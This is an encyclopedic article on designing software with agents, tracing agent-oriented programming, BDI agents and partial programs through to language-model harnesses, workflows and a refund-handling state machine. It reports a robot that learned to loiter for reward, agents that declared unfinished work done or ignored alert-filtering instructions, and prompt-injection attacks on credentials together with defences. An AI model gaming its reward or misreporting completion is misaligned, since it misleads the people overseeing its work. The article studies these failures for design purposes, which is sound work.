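# Intelligent agents as a way of designing software

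## From agent-oriented programming to language-model agents

In software engineering, an agent is a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and observing the result. Developers state what the program should achieve and what it must not do, and leave many of the steps to a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules. Today that component is usually a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Programming with agents is about thirty years older than these models, and the early agents did not learn.

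### A written rule and a learned choice

Suppose an online shop wants software to handle refunds. A conventional program encodes part of the decision in a line such as `if amount > 200: ask_supervisor(order)`. Anyone who reads the line can tell what the program will do with an order of $199 or $201. Now suppose a customer writes that one of two lamps arrived cracked and a replacement would be fine, but the family moves abroad on Friday. A language model can respond even though no developer wrote a condition for that message, perhaps by looking up the order or asking for the new address. It computes the response from its weights, billions of numbers set during training, so nobody can point to a line of code that produced it. Delegating the choice to a model lets the program handle cases nobody listed, but the developer can no longer predict its answers by reading the code.

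The refund agent has four tools, which are functions the model can call through the surrounding software. The agent uses them to look up an order, issue a refund, ask a supervisor and message the customer. Any refund above $200 needs the supervisor's approval. The model only produces text, so ordinary software, called the harness, does the rest. The harness runs the loop around the model, supplies it with context such as the customer's message, executes the tools and applies limits. It can also save a trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's inputs, outputs and actions in one run.

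The specification is everything the developers state about intended behaviour: goals, acceptance conditions, permissions, prohibitions and limits. The $200 rule is a constraint, a condition that the agent's actions must satisfy whatever its goal. Developers can write a constraint as an instruction to the model, in which case compliance depends on the model. They can also enforce it in code, for example by making the refund tool reject any payment over $200 that lacks a recorded approval.

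Much of the disagreement about agents concerns control flow, the order of a program's steps and the conditions that decide which comes next. In a workflow, written code fixes the control flow and the model works only within given steps, such as sorting complaints into categories. In a model-directed agent, the model chooses the next step and decides when to stop. An agent that communicates with other agents or with its own tools also needs a protocol, meaning agreed message types and rules of exchange. Usually one party, the provider, supplies the model or agent, and another, the deployer (here the shop), puts it to use and sets its task and permissions.

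### Agents without learning

The computer scientist Yoav Shoham coined the phrase "agent-oriented programming" in 1989. In *Agent-oriented programming*, Shoham (1993) defined an agent as an entity whose state a programmer views as made up of mental components such as beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments. By this definition anything can be an agent, including a light switch that transmits current whenever it "believes" we want it. Shoham granted that this description is coherent but said it gains us nothing, because we already understand switches. He accepted a mental term only if it had a precise theory, the machine demonstrably obeyed that theory, and the theory helped someone design or analyse the system.

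Shoham contrasted agents with objects. Object-oriented programming builds a system from modules that can hold any kind of data and respond to any kind of message. Shoham's agents are more restricted. An agent's state consists of beliefs, commitments and the like, its messages come in types such as inform, request, promise and decline, and its behaviour must satisfy conditions such as honesty and consistency.

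Commitment is the least familiar of these notions and the most useful here. In Shoham's logic, one agent can have an obligation to another that a statement will be true at some time. A decision is an obligation to oneself, so an agent can cancel its own decisions but cannot release itself from its obligations to others. Agents commit only to what they believe they can do. At regular intervals, each agent reads its messages, updates its beliefs and commitments, and carries out the commitments that are due. In AGENT-0, the small language Shoham used to try out the idea, the programmer writes the conditions under which an agent takes on new commitments, and an interpreter runs this cycle.

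One of Shoham's examples, adapted from John McCarthy, resembles the refund agent. A passenger with a seat on one flight asks an airline's clerk program for a seat on a conflicting flight. The clerk replies that it may not double-book. The passenger tells it to get permission, the clerk asks its supervisor, and the supervisor refuses. Shoham's sample code leaves out the supervisor for simplicity but keeps the ban on double-booking. The clerk commits to issuing a boarding pass only if it believes that seats remain and has no commitment to issue the same passenger another pass for that time. Shoham acknowledged that AGENT-0's agents are "completely gullible" and accept any fact that anyone tells them. A refund agent that worked the same way would believe a customer who said the supervisor had already approved the refund.

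A second line of work began from the problem of acting while the world changes. A system that recalculates the best course after every event may spend its time calculating instead of acting, while one that always finishes what it started may follow a plan long after it has stopped making sense. To address this, Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, described an agent that stores beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs describe the likely state of the environment. Desires are the agent's objectives, several of which may conflict. Intentions record the agent's current course of action, which it follows until a stated condition ends the commitment. On each cycle, the interpreter turns new events into options and adds selected options to the intentions. It then executes the next action if one is due, and drops goals that it has achieved or that have become impossible.

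Rao and Georgeff were testing the approach on air traffic at Sydney airport, with live radar data. Their system, OASIS, ran as many as seventy or eighty agents at once, one for each arriving aircraft and several for the airspace as a whole. The agent that sequenced the landings kept its order until every aircraft had landed, or until it no longer believed that the next one could meet its assigned time. A change in the wind alone did not trigger a recalculation, although classical decision theory would have required one.

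The options themselves came from people. Developers wrote them as plans, each with a triggering event, a precondition and a body of actions or subgoals. An aircraft could meet its landing time in many ways, yet the plans in OASIS offered only the trajectories that used the least fuel. In 1996 Rao turned the scheme into a programming language, AgentSpeak, in which the refund rule takes two plans:

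```
+!refund(Order) : amount(Order, A) & A <= 200 <- issue_refund(Order).
+!refund(Order) : amount(Order, A) & A > 200  <- ask_supervisor(Order).
```

The event comes before the colon (here, a new goal to refund an order), the condition after the colon, and the action after the arrow. The interpreter chooses between plans at run time, so the program has no single fixed sequence of steps. But a person wrote every plan, and the agent has no plan for the family with the cracked lamp.

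Hand-written plans could still make agents' behaviour easier to change. Rao and Georgeff reported that replacing Fortran rules with plans in an air-combat simulator cut the time needed to change the pilots' tactics from two months to less than a day. This is the developers' own before-and-after comparison, and it measures how quickly people could edit the agents' behaviour, not how well the agents handled unforeseen situations.

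### Learning from users, and objectives in place of instructions

Hodjat, Savoie and Amamiya's *An Adaptive Agent Oriented Software Architecture* describes a 1998 design from Kyushu University in Japan that places learning inside the agents. Each agent wraps a specialised program, which can be of any kind, in a communication unit and a reward unit. The communication unit compares each request with stored patterns and estimates its confidence in the closest match. If the confidence is too low, the agent forwards the request to another agent that seems better suited. If nothing matches reliably, it picks at random, favouring the likelier options.

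One example is a map that responds to speech and gestures. A request with a word like "shift" goes to an agent that moves the map, while one with "bigger" or "I can't see" goes to an agent that magnifies it. A feedback agent interprets the user's reactions. It can treat a repeated command or a dissatisfied remark as a negative reward, which is passed back through the agents that produced the response. Those agents store new patterns for each user that might help them distinguish the confused cases later. Engineers load the starting policy and decide how much of it learning may override, and a reset restores the original.

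Hodjat and colleagues described a design but gave no measurements. A map is also a low-risk place to try it, since the user can correct a wrong guess with one more command. A refund agent that guessed which tool to use might pay out money by mistake.

IBM had a different motive. In 2001 it warned that computer systems, some with tens of millions of lines of code, were becoming too complex for skilled staff to install and tune. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) proposed systems that manage themselves according to policies, in which administrators state their objectives but not how to achieve them. Each element would pair a resource, such as a database or a server, with a manager that monitors the resource, analyses what it finds, plans a response and executes it. In one example, an accounting system installs an upgrade, tests find faulty output in three of the new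 modules, and the system reverts to its old version. A diagnostic element then infers from log files which module is at fault and sends a report to a human developer.

Kephart and Chess were describing a research goal. They expected self-managing systems to greatly reduce human error, but the main hazard they saw was that these systems would also magnify the consequences of any mistake people made in stating the goals. A policy affects behaviour only indirectly, through many smaller decisions, so tracing a fault back to the policy would be very hard. They asked for work on ways to help people state goals correctly, and on systems that behave reasonably when people have not. They also expected trust to grow in stages. Early systems would gather information for administrators, later ones would suggest actions, and people would let the software make and act on low-level decisions only after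 that.

### Partial programs

Shoham's airline clerk followed conditions that a programmer had written, while Kephart and Chess hoped that people would one day write little beyond the objectives. A partial program falls between these extremes and offers a common way to describe both. The developer writes an ordinary program but marks some places as choice points, where the program could continue in several ways. A learning algorithm makes those choices. The code repository *programmable-reinforcement-learning*, which contains ALisp, one such language, calls the result a "completion".

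In 2000, Andre and Russell worked out a version of this in *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its choices to collect more. Their test case was a simulated robot that delivers mail in a building, patrols for occasional extra rewards, and has to keep its battery charged and its camera lens clean. The written program made the robot break off its patrol when mail arrived and clean the lens when it got dirty. It left open the robot's routes and the order in which to visit the patrol points.

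Between two choice points the written program runs by itself, and the learner only keeps count of the reward. Write Q(w, a) for the learner's estimate of the total future reward from taking option a at choice point w. When the robot reaches the next choice point, w′, the learner updates the estimate:

Q(w, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(w, a) + α · [ r + β · max Q(w′, u) ]

Here r is the reward collected on the way, β discounts later rewards, and the maximum runs over the options u available at w′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the new evidence shifts the old estimate. Andre and Russell proved that with suitable learning rates the process converges to the best behaviour the program allows. The robot's world has 38,400 states, but the program left choices open in only 7,816 situations, so the written parts reduced the number of values to learn from 307,200 to 15,800.

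"Best" in that theorem means best by the reward, which can differ from what the designers expect. Andre and Russell had assumed that the robot would patrol whenever there was no mail to deliver. But their rewards penalized late mail so heavily that the robot earned more by waiting in the mail room. It learned to loiter there by misusing the routine for travelling to a destination, which the program allowed. When they changed the program to prevent loitering, the robot learned to travel as intended but earned less reward. Andre and Russell saw this as a natural cycle of debugging, in which the designer examines what the agent has learned and adjusts the fixed part of the program. Two years later, Andre and Russell (2002), in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the method to a language that is essentially Lisp with choice points added, and found that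 agents could transfer skills learned on one problem to another.

A language-model agent fits the same description, though imperfectly. The harness is the part the developer writes, and every call to the model is a choice point. A developer could give the refund agent one choice point, the category of the complaint, and let code do everything else. Another developer could let the model pick the next tool after every result. The $200 check could go in the fixed code or in the instructions the model reads. Most disputes over how to build such agents are about where to put the choice points and what to keep fixed around them.

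The comparison is strained because the choices get made differently. Andre and Russell could prove where their robot's learning would end up because it chose from short lists of options and trained on the rewards of its own task. No comparable theorem covers a language model, which can write anything to a customer and which its provider trained on other material, usually with no knowledge of the shop.

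### Software 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, gave this shift its best-known names. His 2017 essay *Software 2.0* uses "Software 1.0" for explicit instructions written by a programmer. In Software 2.0, the developer specifies a goal for the program's behaviour, such as fitting a set of examples, and training finds network weights that meet it. Willison (2022) reproduces a passage in which Karpathy compares training to compiling, with the dataset and the rough design of the network as the source code. Karpathy adds that most of the development work is now collecting and cleaning labelled examples. In the shop example, the line with the $200 condition is Software 1.0, while a network trained on thousands of old complaints, each labelled with what the staff decided, would be Software 2.0.

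Such a network learns before release and then doesn't change until someone trains it again. The agents that Hodjat, Savoie and Amamiya designed also adapted in use, so their behaviour could depend on what users had done earlier. This difference is easy to miss with a language model, because the same weights give different answers when the harness supplies different text. If the refund agent keeps notes on past customers and reads them before the next case, it adapts in use even though its weights stay the same. Without such notes, its behaviour can still change when the shop edits the instructions or the provider replaces the model.

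Karpathy added Software 3.0 in a 2025 keynote in San Francisco. Here the program is English text that a language model carries out. The shop would write a page describing its refund policy and would need no labelled complaints. An online summary of the keynote, *Talk: Andrej Karpathy: Software Is Changing (Again)*, also sets out his case for partial autonomy. Language models have encyclopedic recall, but they make things up, answer inconsistently and remember poorly. Karpathy therefore favoured products in which the model proposes changes and a person checks them, in quick cycles, with a display that makes the changes easy to review. He also recommended an "autonomy slider", a control that sets how much the model may do on its own. The shop's threshold works similarly. At $0 a person approves every refund, and raising the threshold lets the model decide more of them.

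In October 2025, Karpathy thought really useful agents might take another ten years, according to *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), a column on the Chinese news portal Ifeng (凤凰网). By March 2026 he had handed most of his programming to agents and hardly wrote code by hand any more, and in May he joined the AI company Anthropic. This is one expert's experience, and it comes from programming, where a developer can often test the agent's work before anyone relies on it. A refund is harder to test in advance, and the shop may not get the money back.

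## The case for giving the agent a goal and letting it choose the steps

Developers who favour this approach would give the refund agent a goal, a set of tools and a few firm limits, and let the model decide the order of steps. They expect models to keep improving, so they want to minimise code that assumes the model needs help. The companies that sell the models make this case most strongly, and much of the evidence comes from their own products.

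### The agent loop

A model-directed agent runs on a short loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The same steps work for refunds:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + customer's message
repeat:
    reply = model(context)
    if reply requests no tool: stop
    result = run the requested tool
    context = context + reply + result
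```

This code contains nothing about lamps or money. Suppose the family's two lamps cost $120 each. On the first pass, the model requests an order lookup. The harness runs it and appends the result, which includes the prices and the eight-day replacement time. The context now contains that replacement time and the customer's remark about moving on Friday, and on the second pass the model requests a $120 refund for the cracked lamp. The refund tool issues the refund because the amount is under the limit. On the third pass, the model requests a message telling the customer about the refund. On the fourth, it writes a closing note without requesting a tool, and the loop stops.

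If both lamps had arrived cracked, the model might have requested $240. The tool would have returned a refusal citing the lack of a supervisor's approval on record, and the harness would have appended that text like any other result. On the next pass, the model could ask the supervisor. A developer wrote the approval check without scripting this sequence of steps.

The test for stopping is weak because the loop ends when the model requests no more tools, whether or not the customer got the right refund. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in several harnesses and found that many failures occurred at this point, when an agent took its own check as proof that it had finished.

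The loop also gets more expensive as it runs, because the harness sends the whole history with every call. If the first context has p tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and each pass adds s more, then n calls send np + s·n(n−1)/2 tokens in total, which grows with the square of n. Providers reduce the cost by reusing earlier computation for any opening stretch of text that hasn't changed, so when a setting changes mid-conversation, Codex adds a new message instead of editing earlier ones. The context window also limits how many tokens one call can hold. An agent handling a refund rarely gets near this limit, but one that works for hours does. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, a step called compaction.

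### Rules that outlast the weakness they were written for

The main argument for this approach is that the rules in a harness can become outdated. Developers add them to make up for things a model does badly. The next model may not need them, but they remain, adding cost and sometimes getting in the way. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) advises developers to keep asking "what can I stop doing?"

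Anthropic's standard example comes from its work on long coding tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it approached what it took to be the end of its context window. Compaction didn't fix this, so Anthropic had the harness clear the window and start a fresh agent with a written handover of the work so far. The resets helped, but they used extra tokens, added delay, and worked only if the handover included everything important. The next model, Claude Opus 4.5, largely stopped wrapping up early, so the resets had become "dead weight" and the engineers removed them.

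Written instructions can also become outdated. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut over 80% of the standing instructions in its coding agent, Claude Code, for newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. One of the old rules told the model not to comment code by default, which was wrong for projects that rely on detailed comments. The new instruction is to match the surrounding code.

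Martin (2026), in *Unhobbling agent harnesses*, tested two such safeguards on a small support-desk benchmark that involves refunds. Instructing the agent to look the order up again after every refund or escalation raised the average cost per ticket from 1.59 to 1.95 cents, about 23%, with no gain in performance. Having a second model review every tool call raised the cost from 1.81 to 3.42 cents, about 89%, and did not improve accuracy.

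A shop should be cautious about dropping its reviewer on this evidence. The benchmark had 44 tickets, and a mistake that happens once in a hundred tickets has about a 64% chance of not appearing in a sample that small. The reviewer cost 1.6 cents a ticket, so it would pay for itself by stopping one wrongful $200 refund in every 12,000 tickets. Finding out whether it does would take a much larger test.

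In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), researchers at the Swiss university EPFL and at Apple, ran a bigger comparison on machine-learning competitions, in which an agent has up to 24 hours to build a model that can compete with human entries. They changed only the harness and kept the agent's language model, the hardware and the time the same. Their own harness was a single long session with a few tools, while the four published ones added machinery such as search trees and teams of specialised agents. With the language model GLM 5.2, the single session won a medal in 62.5% of the competitions, and the best of the others did so in 47.1%. The largest gain they measured came from letting the language model read files and run code directly. The layers they tried adding to that brought no statistically significant improvement.

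This is good evidence for the argument, partly because it doesn't come from a company testing its own agent product. It has limits, though. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, one of the elaborate harnesses did better on average, although the margins of error overlapped. An agent in a machine-learning competition can also score its own attempts on held-back data and try again, whereas the refund agent gets no score and can't take back a payment to try a different amount.

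Other results show that harnesses still matter a great deal for strong models. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in a harness called OpenHands but only 19 in a leaner one called PI. GPT-6 Astra did better in PI, solving 38 tasks there and 31 in OpenHands. Li and colleagues examined matched runs and concluded that the outcome often depended on whether the harness returned a failure in a form the model could use. For example, PI sets no time limit on commands by default, and 34 runs got stuck waiting for a command that never finished. Although a time limit is a rule, it gives the model information it would otherwise lack.

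Anthropic also found limits to simplification. One of its engineers asked a single agent running Opus 4.5 to build a program for making retro video games, then gave the same task to a harness with separate agents for planning, building and testing. The single agent's game did not respond to the controls. The harness produced a playable game at more than twenty times the cost. When the engineer later cut the harness back drastically, the results got worse, and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. With Opus 4.6, the builder no longer needed its work divided into short stages, but the planner and the tester were still worth keeping. In a music program built this way, the tester found that the record button did not record anything.

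These were single projects judged by one engineer, but they fit a distinction in another source. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) distinguishes short tasks, where extra structure mostly makes up for a weak model, from work that spans a whole code repository, where it lets strong models finish what they couldn't finish alone. The Anthropic engineer concluded that as models improve, useful harness work "moves" rather than shrinks.

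The argument also applies only to rules that compensate for a weakness. The $200 threshold is the most the shop is willing to pay out without a second opinion. The shop might raise it for a better model, but that is the shop's decision. Anthropic itself recommends giving each hard-to-reverse action its own tool, to keep firm boundaries around it. If the refund agent could only type general commands, the harness would receive a line of text and have to infer what the command did. A tool such as `issue_refund(order, amount)` gives the harness a number to compare with 200.

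### A harness that can be replaced

If the rules in a harness become outdated, developers need to change the harness without breaking everything around it. Anthropic built Managed Agents, its hosted service for running agents, for this purpose. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) describes how the service divides an agent into three parts. The session is an append-only log of everything that has happened, which means software can add to it but not rewrite it. The harness runs the loop. The sandbox is a closed-off environment where the model can run code and edit files.

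Anthropic compares the design to an operating system. A program that reads a file uses the same command whether the file sits on a disk from the 1970s or a modern drive. In the same way, the three parts of an agent communicate only through a few fixed calls, and engineers can replace whatever lies behind them:

| Call | What it does |
|---|---|
| `execute(name, input)` | Runs a tool or a piece of code and returns text |
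| `provision({resources})` | Sets up a new sandbox |
| `emitEvent(id, event)` | Adds an event to the session log |
| `getEvents()` | Reads a chosen stretch of the log |
| `wake(sessionId)` | Starts a new harness for an existing session |
| `getSession(id)` | Gives the new harness the log |

At first, Anthropic put all three parts in one container, a self-contained package of software and files. If the container failed, the session was lost. A bug in the harness, a dropped network packet and a failed container all looked the same from outside. To find the cause, an engineer had to go into the container, which often held a user's data.

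In the new design, when a sandbox dies, the model receives a tool call error. If the model decides to try again, the harness sets up a new sandbox. If the harness itself crashes, a new one starts, fetches the log and continues from the last event. For example, if the harness crashes just after the refund agent has looked up the lamps, the new harness finds the customer's message and the order in the log, so the customer doesn't have to repeat anything.

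A crash during a payment is harder to handle. If the harness stops after the refund tool has sent the money but before it has logged the result, the replacement harness will find a request with no result and may send the money again. The log alone can't prevent this, so the shop's payment system has to recognise the second request as a repeat, for example because both carry the same refund number.

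The log also helps with compaction, when the harness must choose what stays in the model's context. A summary might drop the remark about Friday, but the session keeps the original, so the harness can fetch it later.

Security was another reason to separate the parts. Agents read text from strangers, and some of it may contain instructions meant to take control of the model, an attack called prompt injection. In the single container, the model's code ran next to the passwords and access tokens for other systems, so an attacker only had to get the model to reveal them. Anthropic could have limited what each token allowed, but that would have relied on another assumption about what a model can't do with limited access. It instead kept the tokens where code in the sandbox can't reach them. Tokens for most outside services are stored in a separate vault. When the model requests a call, a go-between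 program fetches the right token and makes the call, so neither the model nor the harness handles the token.

This protects the token, but the shop can still lose money. A customer who tricks the refund agent into requesting an undeserved $180 refund doesn't need the token, because the go-between attaches it to the request as usual, so the shop still needs checks inside the refund tool.

The separation also made the service faster. Previously, every session had to wait for a container to start, even if the agent never used it. Now the model can begin immediately, and the harness sets up a sandbox only when the model needs one. Anthropic reports that the median wait for the first piece of a response fell by roughly 60%, and that the 95th percentile, the wait that only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by more than 90%. These company figures measure how soon a response begins and don't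 measure how soon a customer gets a refund.

According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), customers define the task, the tools and the guardrails, and Anthropic runs the loop. A shop that used the service would have no harness to maintain, but Anthropic could change the software that selects the model's input. Since November 2026, companies in a private test have been able to run the whole service on their own machines, according to Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026). The announcement also says that when agents work unattended, "the limits have to be built into the system itself."

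### What OpenAI's engineers wrote instead of code

OpenAI tried the approach on a complete software product. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that banned writing code by hand. It began with an empty repository in late August 2025, and Codex agents wrote the application, its tests, its documentation and the internal tools. Five months later the repository held about a million lines. The team, which had grown from three engineers to seven, had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed sets of changes), and hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product.

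Lopopolo estimates that this took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. But in the Latent Space interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, he said that for the first month and a half the work went ten times slower than if he had done it himself. The agents lacked tools and building blocks, which the engineers had to get made first.

Much of the engineers' work went into documentation. They first put all their guidance into one large file, but it crowded out the task, and as rules went out of date the agents couldn't tell which ones still applied. The engineers replaced it with a map of about 100 lines that points to design documents, plans and product specifications elsewhere in the repository. An agent reads the map first and then whatever its task requires. Automatic checks look for missing links and outdated pages.

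They also imposed a strict structure on the code. Within each area of the product, code belongs to one of six layers, from basic data types up to the user interface, and dependencies between layers may run in only one direction. Linters, programs that check code against rules, reject anything else, and their error messages include instructions that the agent can use to fix the problem. Within these limits, the agents decide how to write the code. For example, they must check the structure of incoming data but may choose the method.

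Finally, the engineers turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria, the conditions a result has to meet. Some were measurable, such as a start-up time under 800 milliseconds. The agents could test these without a person's help because they could start the application, click through it and search its logs. Single runs regularly lasted more than six hours.

A refund agent built this way would start with a one-page map to the shop's refund policy, delivery times and warranty terms. Code in the refund tool would enforce the $200 rule and reject any payment above the item's price. The acceptance criteria might require that the refund matches the damaged item and that the customer has received a message explaining the outcome. The agent would choose whether to look up the order or write to the customer first.

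OpenAI's account describes measures that keep the code orderly and maintainable, but Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, found no mention of verifying that the product does what it should (*Harness Engineering*, 2026). She also pointed out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain software. The tenfold speed-up is an estimate, because no second team wrote the same product by hand. The million lines of code are also a weak measure of achievement, since the agents sometimes rewrote parts of public libraries that the team could have used as they were.

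Böckeler also observes that the agents gained their autonomy inside a more constrained design. Lopopolo agrees that agents work best with strict boundaries. The agents copied whatever patterns they found in the repository, including bad ones, so for a while the team's engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. Later they wrote their preferences down as rules and had background agents look for violations. Human review is optional and now mostly happens after a change has gone in.

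Lopopolo says that OpenAI does not yet know how well the structure of such a system will stay coherent over years, where human judgement helps most, or how the system will change as models improve. He also warns against assuming that the results would carry over to another project without a similar investment. In the Latent Space interview, he said that new models created new work for the team. One version could run commands in the background and was less likely to wait for slow ones, so the team rebuilt its build system until it could assemble the program in under a minute.

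### Does complexity make the shift inevitable?

Some supporters go further and say that software has to develop in this direction. In *Agentic Software*, Cao (2026) calls the shift "an inevitable consequence of complexity scaling laws". Cao works at an investment firm in Shenzhen, and the paper contains no experiments of its own, so it is best read as a statement of the view.

A system of n components has n(n−1)/2 pairs, each of which either interacts or doesn't, so there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible patterns of interaction. Four components allow 64 patterns, and ten allow about 35 trillion. Cao argues that people's ability to reason about interactions stays roughly constant, while that of models grows with the computing power used to train them, so only models can reason about systems past a certain size.

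The arithmetic is right, but it counts every system that someone could build from those components. An actual program has one pattern, and nobody needs to examine the other 35 trillion to understand it. Developers also choose patterns that are easy to follow. Six layers could depend on one another in 30 ways, but a rule like OpenAI's, which lets dependencies run in only one direction, allows at most 15. Cao accepts that real systems don't use every configuration, but replies that modular design doesn't change the long-run growth in the number of possible patterns. That number still doesn't measure how hard any one program is to understand.

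If the count were such a measure, it would be a problem for models too. Adding an eleventh component to ten multiplies the count by 1,024, so a model would need about a thousand times the capacity to handle one more component. People have long maintained programs with far more than eleven components, so the count can't be what limits them. Cao gives no measurement that connects a model's capacity to the count.

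The case for agents doesn't depend on their being inevitable. Writing a rule for every message like the one about the cracked lamp would cost a shop more than most of those rules are worth. If a model handles such messages well enough, the shop has reason to use it. That has to be tested, and the test Cao cites on long-running work is discouraging. In EvoClaw, agents make a series of changes to the same software, so early mistakes affect later work. Scores fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38%. Cao regards the gap as temporary, and newer models may have narrowed it since the test came out in early 2026. But EvoClaw tests how well agents handle changes that affect one another, which Cao argues models will do better than people.

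## The case for keeping the order of steps in ordinary code

Other developers would leave fewer decisions to the model. In their version of the refund system, the model reads the complaint and drafts the reply, because ordinary code does those jobs badly. Code that a person can read controls what happens after each step and when the run ends.

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) defends this division by sorting steps into two kinds. Looping, branching and error handling are correct only if they happen exactly as specified, while a summary or a judgement has no single correct output. A model samples its output from a range of possibilities, so it can't guarantee that a loop will run to the end. The paper calls this failure structural, meaning that a more capable model would not remove it. In an example from Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), Claude addresses 35 of the 50 items in a security review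 and declares the job done. A loop in code would reach all 50, although it couldn't ensure that the model reviewed them well. A better model may skip items so rarely that it doesn't matter, so the value of the guarantee depends on how much harm a skipped step would do.

Will Larson, who builds internal tools at the company Imprint, found two cases where an agent failed at a check that ordinary code can do exactly. *Building an internal agent* describes an agent that marked finished code changes in a chat channel. It sometimes marked unfinished ones, and then nobody reviewed them. The agent in *Agents as scaffolding for recurring tasks* had to pass on only critical security alerts, but it let less serious ones through however strongly the instructions forbade it. Larson moved the filter into code, which reads the severity from the alert, and left the model to work out which colleagues to notify.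 He reports that the new version works every time.

### Workflows and agents

Today's vocabulary comes largely from Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, which Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote in December 2024. It distinguishes workflows, where predefined code directs the process, from agents, where the model does. Spring, a widely used Java framework, has its own *Building Effective Agents*, which makes the same distinction. For unclear cases, *Workflow vs. Agent*, a text on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, suggests asking what controls the next action at run time. A system with many branches, retries and votes between models is still a workflow if developers fixed every branch and stopping condition in advance.

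Schluntz and Zhang advised developers to start with the simplest solution, often a single model call, and to add complexity only when it demonstrably helped. They recommended workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended ones. They counted customer support among the natural uses for agents, so they did not clearly recommend a workflow for refunds.

Anthropic's later advice, in *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026), is instead to try a single agent first, with the steps written into its prompt, and to split the task into a workflow only if the agent can't handle it reliably. Since mid-2026, Claude has also been able to write the workflow itself, as a script for the task. Anthropic says in its documentation that this differs from other ways of running several agents in "who holds the plan". The script contains the loop and the branches, and a developer can read it before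 it runs and save it for reuse.

Code that fixes the order of steps is therefore no longer always written by a person. The argument in *LLM-as-Code* still applies, because a loop in the script runs to the end no matter who wrote it, but someone now has to check the script.

### Five patterns and what each leaves to the model

The 2024 article describes five kinds of workflow:

| Pattern | What code decides | What the model decides |
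|---|---|---|
| Chaining | The steps, their order and any checks between them | The content of each step |
| Routing | The possible routes and what happens on each | Which route an input takes |
| Parallel calls | Which calls run together and how to combine the results | The answer to each call |
| Orchestrator with workers | How workers start and return results | What the subtasks are and how to combine the results |
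| Generator with evaluator | The criteria and the maximum number of rounds | The draft, and whether it meets the criteria |

In a chain, one call could extract the facts from a complaint, code could check the order number, and a second call could write the reply. In Anthropic's example of routing, refund requests, technical problems and general questions go to separate processes. Parallel calls can split up a job, with one answering the customer while another screens the message for abuse, or they can all answer the same question, with each answer counted as a vote. An evaluator could send a draft reply back for revision until the draft follows the shop's policy.

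A router or an evaluator affects the path, but it picks from options that developers listed. An orchestrator creates the subtasks after it receives the input, so developers can't map the path beforehand. Given an angry letter about five orders, for example, it might start five investigations or only one. By the run-time test, this pattern already gives the model part of the control flow.

Anthropic has since reclassified the orchestrator with subagents. *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) treats it as a multi-agent architecture, and the company's 2026 guide to workflows lists only sequential, parallel and evaluator patterns. In October 2026 Anthropic advised that using fewer subagents can improve quality while reducing cost and delay.

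### The refund task as a state machine

A state machine is a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them only along transitions that a developer wrote. The shop could build its refund system like this:

| State | What happens | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | Code fetches the order, its prices and the delivery time for a replacement | READ |
| READ | The model turns the customer's message into a claim record | DECIDE; PERSON if the claim is of another kind or the output stays invalid |
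| DECIDE | Code checks whether a replacement would do and, if not, adds up the refund | PAY up to $200; APPROVE above $200; PERSON for a replacement |
| APPROVE | Code sends the record to the supervisor and waits | PAY if the supervisor agrees; PERSON if not |
| PAY | Code issues the refund | WRITE |
| WRITE | The model drafts a message, and code sends it | DONE; PERSON if the draft stays invalid |
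| PERSON | An employee takes over, with everything saved so far | DONE |

The model works in only two of these states, and each call must return output of a stated type. READ has to fill in this record:

```
kind:                 "damaged_item" or "other"
damaged_items:        item numbers from this order
accepts_replacement:  true or false
needed_by:            a date, or "none"
```

For the family with the cracked lamp, the record lists one damaged item, Friday's date and the fact that they would accept a replacement. A replacement takes eight days, too long to arrive by Friday, so DECIDE selects a refund. It reads the $120 price from the order, which is under the limit, so the run moves to PAY. WRITE must return text containing the word `AMOUNT` exactly once, and code replaces that word with the sum paid. The model chooses which items the refund covers but never supplies a price or a total,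 so it can't turn the $120 payment into $1,200.

Before a run leaves READ, code checks that every field in the record is present, that the item numbers belong to this order and that the date has not passed. If a check fails, code sends the error back to the model and asks again, up to three attempts in all. If the third attempt fails, code moves the run to PERSON. Anthropic's workflow scripts use the same method with a default of five attempts, after which the call fails with an error that includes the last validation failure.

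Retries fix slips such as a missing field. They help less when a message doesn't fit the form, because it will probably cause the same trouble each time. So `kind` needs the value "other". Without it, the model could pass the check only by describing a late delivery as a damaged item. Validation also doesn't catch a well-formed answer that is false. If the model names the intact lamp instead of the cracked one, the record still passes because both item numbers belong to the order.

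### Resuming a run without paying twice

The program saves its state and the results so far after every step. If the server fails while the supervisor is considering a request, a new process reads the saved state and goes on waiting. This avoids having the model read the complaint again, which might produce a different record.

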